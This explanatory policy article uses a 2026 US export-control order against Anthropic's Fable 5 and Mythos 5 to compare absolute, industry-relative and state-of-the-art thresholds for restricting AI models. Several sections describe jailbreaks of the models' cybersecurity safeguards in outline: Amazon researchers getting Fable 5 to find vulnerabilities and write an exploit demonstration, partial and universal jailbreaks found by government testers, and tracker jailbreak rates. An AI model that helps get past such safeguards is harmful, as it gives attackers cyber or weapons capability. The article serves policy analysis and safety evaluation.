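# Absolute, industry-relative and state-of-the-art safety thresholds for restricting AI models

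## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the three kinds of threshold

A safety threshold for an AI model is a rule that determines when a government or the model's developer must withdraw the model, delay its release or limit who may use it. These steps are called deployment restrictions, and the finding that leads to one is called the trigger. Thresholds matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, because the skills that help programmers and biologists also help people who want to break into computer networks or build a dangerous virus. Developers add safeguards against misuse, but researchers keep finding ways around them, and a method that works on one company's model sometimes works on its competitors' models too. This raises the question of whether a demonstrated flaw should lead to restrictions on one developer when its competitors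 have the same flaw.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Competitors' models stayed on sale, including some that Anthropic said could do what had alarmed the officials. The controls lasted eighteen days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

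In such a case, a regulator can set a fixed limit, set a limit relative to what competitors already sell, or require the best protection currently in use. The people who argued over Fable 5 used all three standards, mostly without distinguishing them.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and replies during a conversation and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5's safeguards. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival system, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic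 for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It calls this layering of imperfect measures "defense in depth".

Classifiers have difficulty telling attackers from defenders because both ask for similar things. A programmer who asks for a list of the security holes in a piece of code may plan to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is more likely to catch the harmful ones that resemble them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this overblocking the safety margin, and the company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

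A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior. For example, the model might explain one type of software flaw but still refuse to write a program that attacks it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviors, so the user can use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which only unlocks material in the safety margin, meaning material the classifier was blocking out of caution.

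No developer is known to have a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote at the launch that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch an attacker before the method spread.

### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected companies and infrastructure providers could use it, through a program called Project Glasswing, to repair their own systems. On June 9 Anthropic released the successor to the public as Fable 5, with cybersecurity safeguards, and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted. The safeguards were all that prevented ordinary users from using abilities that Anthropic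 considered too dangerous to release widely.

Testers had probed them before the launch. An outside bug bounty, which paid people for reporting weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. One external partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, Anthropic disclosed in the launch post that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. US officials also tested the model. A person close to Anthropic said that they had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The source behind Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government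 had not objected.

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and also raised a concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a less accidental origin, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Axios reported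 that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning.

On Friday, June 12, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Early in the afternoon officials reached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and three calls followed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He used export-control powers whose reach lawyers dispute. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

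The order was aimed at foreigners, but it shut out Americans too because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The rules call this a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as customers overseas. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business customers faced a further complication, according to Greenberg Traurig, because many had built Claude into internal tools and automated workflows that can pass a foreign employee's request to the model without a direct login. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

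The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Dawn reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls since before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave more organizations access to Mythos. The order is therefore an imperfect test of any rule about shared flaws, because the officials who signed it may have had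 other reasons.

### What each side said

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Dario refused". Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly", and he found the refusal hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Much of the complaint concerned Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar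 with the government's thinking said "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the hole or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". A person close to Anthropic denied to Politico that there had been any begging, and said the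 White House had announced a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

The two accounts overlap more than either side admits. Sources on Anthropic's side put the first call at about 1 p.m., more than four hours before the letter arrived. That left enough time for a real argument, and well over the 90 minutes. In Politico's reconstruction, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, which is some way short of both cooperation and the flat refusal described in Sacks's post.

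The public evidence about how serious the finding was mostly favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But some caution is warranted because most of what the public knows about the report's contents comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The officials who spoke to Politico described the National Security Agency's check only by its result. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic mentioned the code that demonstrated an exploit in its June 30 account but not in its June 12 statement.

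The government's better argument rests on how capable the underlying model is, not on how bad this particular finding was. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the model without safeguards too risky for the public. If people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 carries much of that risk. An administration official made a related point to Axios, saying that other companies' models were no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that the same trick works on a competitor's model, because the model behind the competitor's safeguards is weaker.

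Anthropic replied that the trick had not reached Fable 5's strong abilities either. From the record, I think the two sides' real disagreement was over what a small weakness proves.

It may show only that one low-risk request got past the safeguards, or that the safeguards on Mythos-level abilities are weaker than their developer believes. The UK institute's partial progress towards a universal jailbreak somewhat supports the second reading, but thousands of hours of testing produced no complete universal jailbreak, which counts against it.

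### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks stalled that Tuesday and then resumed, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. Lutnick's permission covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations. It did not cover Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

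The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This can make sense, because risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what the model will do. A bank's security team using a model without safeguards may pose less danger than the general public using one with them.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing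 power for joint research.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to catch the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic wrote that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to the weaker model for the time being. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic gave no new figure when it announced the change. The change therefore made the product somewhat worse for programmers, and whether it also made them safer depends on whether the original finding was dangerous.

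According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old ones, it is hard to say what standard Fable 5 had failed on June 12. Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to lift the controls. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for all.

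### Three rules for the same flaw

Such a rule limits *R*, the risk of a developer's model. *R* is roughly the harm to expect from the model, given what it can do, how often its safeguards fail and how many people try to misuse it.

Under an **absolute bar**, the regulator restricts a model when

*R* > *T*

where *T* is a fixed level. Competitors do not come into it. The administration official's remark to Axios has this form, except that the official drew the line at a level of capability: any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government first. The harshest possible version sets *T* at zero, so that any working jailbreak is enough. That is the standard Anthropic warned about, and its warning holds for that version, since every safeguard in use has some narrow jailbreak. A higher *T* need not halt anything.

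Under an **industry-relative baseline**, the regulator restricts a model when

*R* > *B* + *m*

where *B* is the level of risk that models already on the market pose and *m* is a margin of tolerance. The difference *R* − *B* is the model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic argued along these lines when it wrote that its defenses made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of existing models. The same idea runs through a scale for rating jailbreaks that the company began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the order. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak scores low if weaker AI models can already do the same. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of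 it.

Under a **state-of-the-art standard**, the regulator looks at the safeguards. If *s* is the strength of a model's safeguards and *S* is that of the best ones shown to work in deployed models, the regulator restricts the model when

*s* < *S*

A developer passes if it uses every proven measure, however much risk remains, and fails if it skips them, even if its model is too weak to do much damage. Anthropic also made this argument when it wrote that tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model.

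To see how the rules sort developers, suppose that developers A, B and C sell equally capable models and face equal numbers of harmful attempts. For every million attempts, A's model gives dangerous help 2 times, B's 5 times and C's 40 times. A and B use the best known safeguards, which happen to fit A's model slightly better. C does not use them. A researcher then finds a prompt that gets past A's safeguards, and the same prompt works on the other two models.

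Because the models are equally capable, the failure rate can stand in for *R*. An absolute threshold *T* of 10 per million restricts only developer C. Lowering *T* to 3 also restricts developer B, which already takes every known precaution, and lowering it to 1 restricts all three developers. For the relative threshold, suppose the regulator takes the middle model's rate of 5 as the market level and allows a margin of 5. Only developer C then exceeds the limit. If the regulator instead takes the riskiest model on sale as the market level, no developer exceeds the limit. The state-of-the-art threshold restricts only developer C.

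No choice of *T*, *m* or market level restricts developer A alone, and neither does the state-of-the-art standard. But if the regulator simply acts on the report it has received, A goes offline while a model that fails twenty times as often stays on sale. This was Anthropic's complaint in June.

The result changes once the models differ in capability. Suppose developer A's model is so much stronger that each of its dangerous answers does 50 times as much harm as one from a competitor. On the same scale, its risk is then 100, against 5 for developer B and 40 for developer C. An absolute bar at 60 now restricts only developer A, as does a relative baseline that takes developer C's 40 as the market level and allows a margin of 20. Developer A still meets the state-of-the-art standard. The officials' case against Fable 5 holds only if the model's dangerous answers similarly do much more harm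 than those of its competitors, and the jailbreak unlocks those more harmful answers.

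## How to establish that competitors share a flaw

A developer that says its competitors have the same flaw may mean several different things. On June 12, Anthropic officials told the government that Amazon's jailbreak could be achieved with other models, according to Axios. In its statement that evening, Anthropic made a different point, that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities with no bypass at all. A model that answers a request freely has no safeguard there to break. Three questions need separate answers:

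- Does the same jailbreak work on other models? A tester can try it on competitors' models that normally refuse the request.
- Can other models produce the same output without a jailbreak? Here the tester simply asks them and compares the results.
- Does the jailbreak unlock abilities that only this model has? This takes harder tasks, ones that every other available model fails even when it cooperates.

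If a jailbreak works on every model, the whole industry needs to fix it. If other models give the same output freely, taking one model offline denies attackers very little. But a jailbreak might work on ten models but yield nothing new from nine of them and a serious attack from the tenth. The tenth is then more dangerous, even though all ten share the flaw.

### The retests after Amazon's report

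Amazon's report could not show how Fable 5 compared with its competitors, because the researchers tested only Claude models. Katie Moussouris describes their work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly recorded vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 at first refused to review the code, but the researchers got past the refusal. They then turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works, in several manual steps.

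Anthropic ran the comparison with competitors itself. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, it said that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. It then tested the one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

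The retest is good evidence about whether models produce equal output. If Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, doing so does not take Mythos-level skill. But Anthropic gave no success rates or numbers of attempts, so a model that succeeded once in fifty tries would count the same as one that succeeded every time. Five of the eight models are Anthropic's own, and none comes from Google, Meta or xAI. Some of the test code was also easy, since its vulnerabilities were publicly recorded and a model may have read about them during training.

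The retest is much weaker evidence of whether the same jailbreak works on other models. By Anthropic's account, competitors' models found the vulnerabilities without one. They had the same ability as Fable 5, but only Fable 5 had a restriction on it, so "shared flaw" is a slightly misleading name for the failure of that restriction in June.

Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended", and that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She argued that defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the repair, so removing that ability would make the model worse at defense. She added that other US models had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and had, or would soon have, almost the same capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports her view a little differently, saying that she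 considers the jailbreak easy but thinks Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using it. An official could accept her facts and still conclude that the risk outweighs the value.

Her prediction about the repair was half right: Anthropic's new classifier did stop the technique, but at the cost of more false alarms.

The security experts who signed the open letter reached the same conclusion as Anthropic. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that people could reproduce the results on GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi, and that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". However, Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their signatures add little to the evidence about what Amazon found, though they are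 useful evidence of what defenders use AI for every day.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gave Fable 5's safeguards a favorable verdict, but that doesn't answer any of the three questions. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and Anthropic's account of the verdict includes no comparison with other companies' models.

### The argument from greater capability

The strongest reply to Anthropic is to accept the retest's results but deny that they matter. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks argued that the jailbreak had breached the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. A flaw in guardrails matters more when they block access to more dangerous abilities, even if the first person to exploit it obtains only something harmless.

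Press accounts are sometimes unclear about what the researchers accessed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* says the researchers got past the guardrails to "access the underlying Mythos model". In one sense, every Fable 5 user accesses that model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The disputed claim is that the researchers accessed the abilities that distinguish the model from others.

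Two weeks after the order, the government applied its argument to OpenAI as well, limiting the release of GPT-5.6 because, according to an Axios source, the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* and expected a lot of confusion between what only Mythos can do and the ability to replicate any one of its findings. A company can cite one replicated finding as proof that its model is nothing special, and an official can cite the same finding as proof that a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

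So how much more capable was the model behind Fable 5's safeguards? The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the main one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model starts by exploring the network and has to end in full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, then the next best model. AISI later tested a newer version and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

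| Model | "The Last Ones", full completions in 10 attempts | "Cooling Tower", full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these tests. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order did little for national security because GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capability throughout. Cody reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but AISI's later post reports three. By AISI's figure, GPT-5.5 succeeded as often as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as often as the newer version.

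Ten attempts per model are also very few. If the two models were equally good at "The Last Ones" and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get six or more of those nine by luck about 18% of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower" also favor Mythos Preview, so it probably was better, but these two tests alone cannot show by how much.

Combining results from more tests makes it easier to tell whether two models are equally capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The two models had looked equal earlier, partly because some testers used an early version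 of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

The Fable 5 dispute depends on Epoch AI's distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but its lead in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and companies were suddenly spending a lot more on the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited internet program, had Mythos Preview examine their code, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than their earlier tools.

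Amazon's report mostly concerned finding vulnerabilities, where Fable 5's underlying model had its smallest lead. Its lead was largest in writing exploits, but the report included only one, which was easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to write. The officials were right that the model was unusually capable, but the published evidence does not show that this jailbreak gave access to its unusual abilities. Showing that would require using the jailbreak to get an exploit that GPT-5.5 and the other models cannot write. The National Security Agency may have tried this when it examined Amazon's findings, but the officials who described its work reported no such result.

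#### Does a small breach stay small?

In response to the capability argument, Anthropic says that Amazon reached only the safety margin around dangerous requests, not the dangerous requests themselves. In a follow-up post, the company classifies identifying vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and it blocks much of this work only as a precaution. It classifies developing exploits as high-risk, along with finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find.

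The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category, but the exploit demonstration does not, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the things that Fable 5 should block. There are good reasons to treat this demonstration as minor, including Haiku 4.5's success and the manual work that Moussouris describes. But those reasons concern how useful the output was to an attacker, and the request's risk category alone would have suggested something more serious.

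The safety-margin argument also assumes that a jailbreak which reaches the outer band will not go deeper with more work. AISI's tests before the launch give some reason to doubt this. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from Fable 5's model card that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. This was the progress towards a universal jailbreak that Anthropic disclosed at the launch.

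GPT-5.5 did worse, since AISI found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours, according to CNAS. The June comparison was therefore between a stronger model whose safeguards had partly failed and a weaker model whose safeguards had failed completely. Which was more useful to an attacker depends on how much of each model's ability a jailbreak makes available. AISI's network simulations do not measure this, because they test what a model can do when the tester directs it to attack.

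### What a fair comparison needs

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for reported jailbreaks. Government testers would reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on models from across the industry before judging how severe the problem is. Testing variants matters because a competitor's model may refuse the exact prompts in a report but comply with slightly different ones. In June the government acted on a report about one company's models, and the restricted company provided the comparison with other companies' models afterwards.

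Testing several models side by side requires giving them the same tasks, and the tasks must be hard enough to reveal differences between the models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cybersecurity exercises every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A tester who used only those tasks would conclude that the models were nearly equal.

Competitors' models also have to be tested with the same effort. AISI limited the models in those exercises to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 fell short on the sixth task under that limit but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In the network simulations, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that more would still help. The same applies to human testers. If experts attack one model for thousands of hours and a single researcher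 attacks another for an afternoon, the first will look worse simply because it was tested harder.

Test dates matter because a model and its safeguards can change while the name stays the same. A later version of Mythos Preview scored twice as high on "The Last Ones" as an earlier one. Fable 5's July classifier blocks what its June classifier let through, so officials would have learned nothing about the June version from a comparison that used the July one.

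Testers must also decide whether they are testing a product or the model inside it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 made the two hard to separate. When the safeguards passed a prompt to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a careless tester could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Outside developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback. For a decision about public access, the product is the right thing to test, because an attacker would use the product. The bare model matters for the capability argument. Comparing one company's bare model with another's finished product doesn't help with either the access decision or the capability argument.

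Finally, the tester should have no stake in the result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that other models could do the same, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and builds competing models. Outsiders often cannot check the companies' own figures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, because they relied on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. The practice is common among frontier developers, and Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more about its model comparisons than OpenAI or Google do.

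### How far developers differ

Public trackers now provide part of what was missing in June. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs new models through the same private tests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It also holds contests in which people attack models without knowing which one they face. Two of its tests measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

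| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Gemini 4 Neon fails about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and about twice as often on biological ones. Neither test covers the kind of cybersecurity request at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, so even a complete set of these figures would not have settled it.

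A tracker with different aims can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. A wide safety margin like Fable 5's can only help a model in Gray Swan's weapons tests, but it can lower the model's score in this index. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it means that a gap between a closed and an open model may come from the classifiers and not from how the developers trained the models to refuse. The index also has ties to the industry, since the risk categories published with it come from a partnership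 with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models.

The gap between developers is widest in Gray Swan's November contest, which covered 24 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and in 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. How much this protects a model depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt were independent, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 3% chance of breaking the stronger model and a 70% chance of breaking the weaker one. After a thousand attempts, the chances would be about 95% and practically 100%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts. If testers check only whether a model can be broken, they will therefore find, given enough time, that every developer shares the flaw. To distinguish between developers, regulators need to know how often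 the safeguards fail, how much work each failure takes, and what the attacker gains.

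## Fixed safety bars that ignore what competitors do

To use an absolute bar, a regulator chooses a harm, decides how much of it to tolerate, measures the model, allows for error in the measurement, and restricts the model if it exceeds the limit.

### Setting the limit

The harm has to be defined specifically enough to be counted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The regulator must also specify the region and period in which harm is counted. A 12-month period would fit the business year but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

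How strict a risk limit should be depends on how much it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

Regulators have mostly copied the tolerable level from other industries, where levels vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The loosest comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the strictest from Swiss rules on tunnels and fixed installations. Some regulators set two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between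 two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

Measuring whether a model meets a fixed bar is hard because a tester has to estimate its failure rate from a sample. Developers A, B and C from the earlier example have true rates of 2, 5 and 40 failures per million harmful attempts, so a bar of 1 per million restricts all three and a bar of 10 restricts only C. But the tester doesn't know these rates. To be 95% confident that a model is under the bar of 10, the tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. A's model would manage that only about 55% of the time, and B's about 22%, so a cautious regulator who required this result would often restrict developers who meet the bar. More testing makes this mistake much less likely. With 3 million attempts and up to 20 failures allowed, A would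 almost always pass, B would pass about nine times in ten, and C would practically never pass.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a developer to add safeguards, notify the regulator or pay for deeper testing by outsiders, rather than withdraw the model.

### Risk, capability and safeguard strength

The bars of 1 and 10 apply to safeguard strength, because they are based on how often the safeguards fail. A bar on risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. A bar on capability, such as the Mythos-level line that an administration official proposed, is based at first on what the model can do, regardless of its safeguards.

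The same model can pass one of these bars and fail another. In the version of the example where developer A's model is far more capable than its competitors', A fails the risk bar of 60 but passes a safeguard bar of 10. A also fails a capability bar set at its model's level, however good its safeguards are. Developer C fails the safeguard bar even if its model is too weak to help anyone do serious damage.

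AI developers mostly use capability bars. They promise to strengthen safeguards before going further if a model reaches a stated level of skill at, for example, hacking or biology. They use these bars mainly because capability is easier to measure than risk. A developer can give its model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets are defended. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know their models and users, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. There are also few past incidents on which to base an estimate.

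Capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The same hacking skill is more dangerous when software companies are slow to fix their products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when a developer doesn't tie them to a concrete accident or attack. A developer can set its bar too high or too low as a result. If it considers whether a skill *could* cause a catastrophe but not how likely that is, it may set the bar too low and hold back a fairly safe model.

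As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit, and base their decisions mostly on those capabilities. Until risk estimates improve, the risk limit would inform decisions but not determine them.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has a numerical safety bar that works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any system failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airliner, to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to crashes as a whole. It loosens to about one in 10 million for failures that could kill or seriously injure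 a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that might cause milder injuries.

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them:

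10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience because adding up every hazard had proved impractical. The FAA still uses it because aircraft designed with it and its accompanying engineering rules have had an acceptable safety record.

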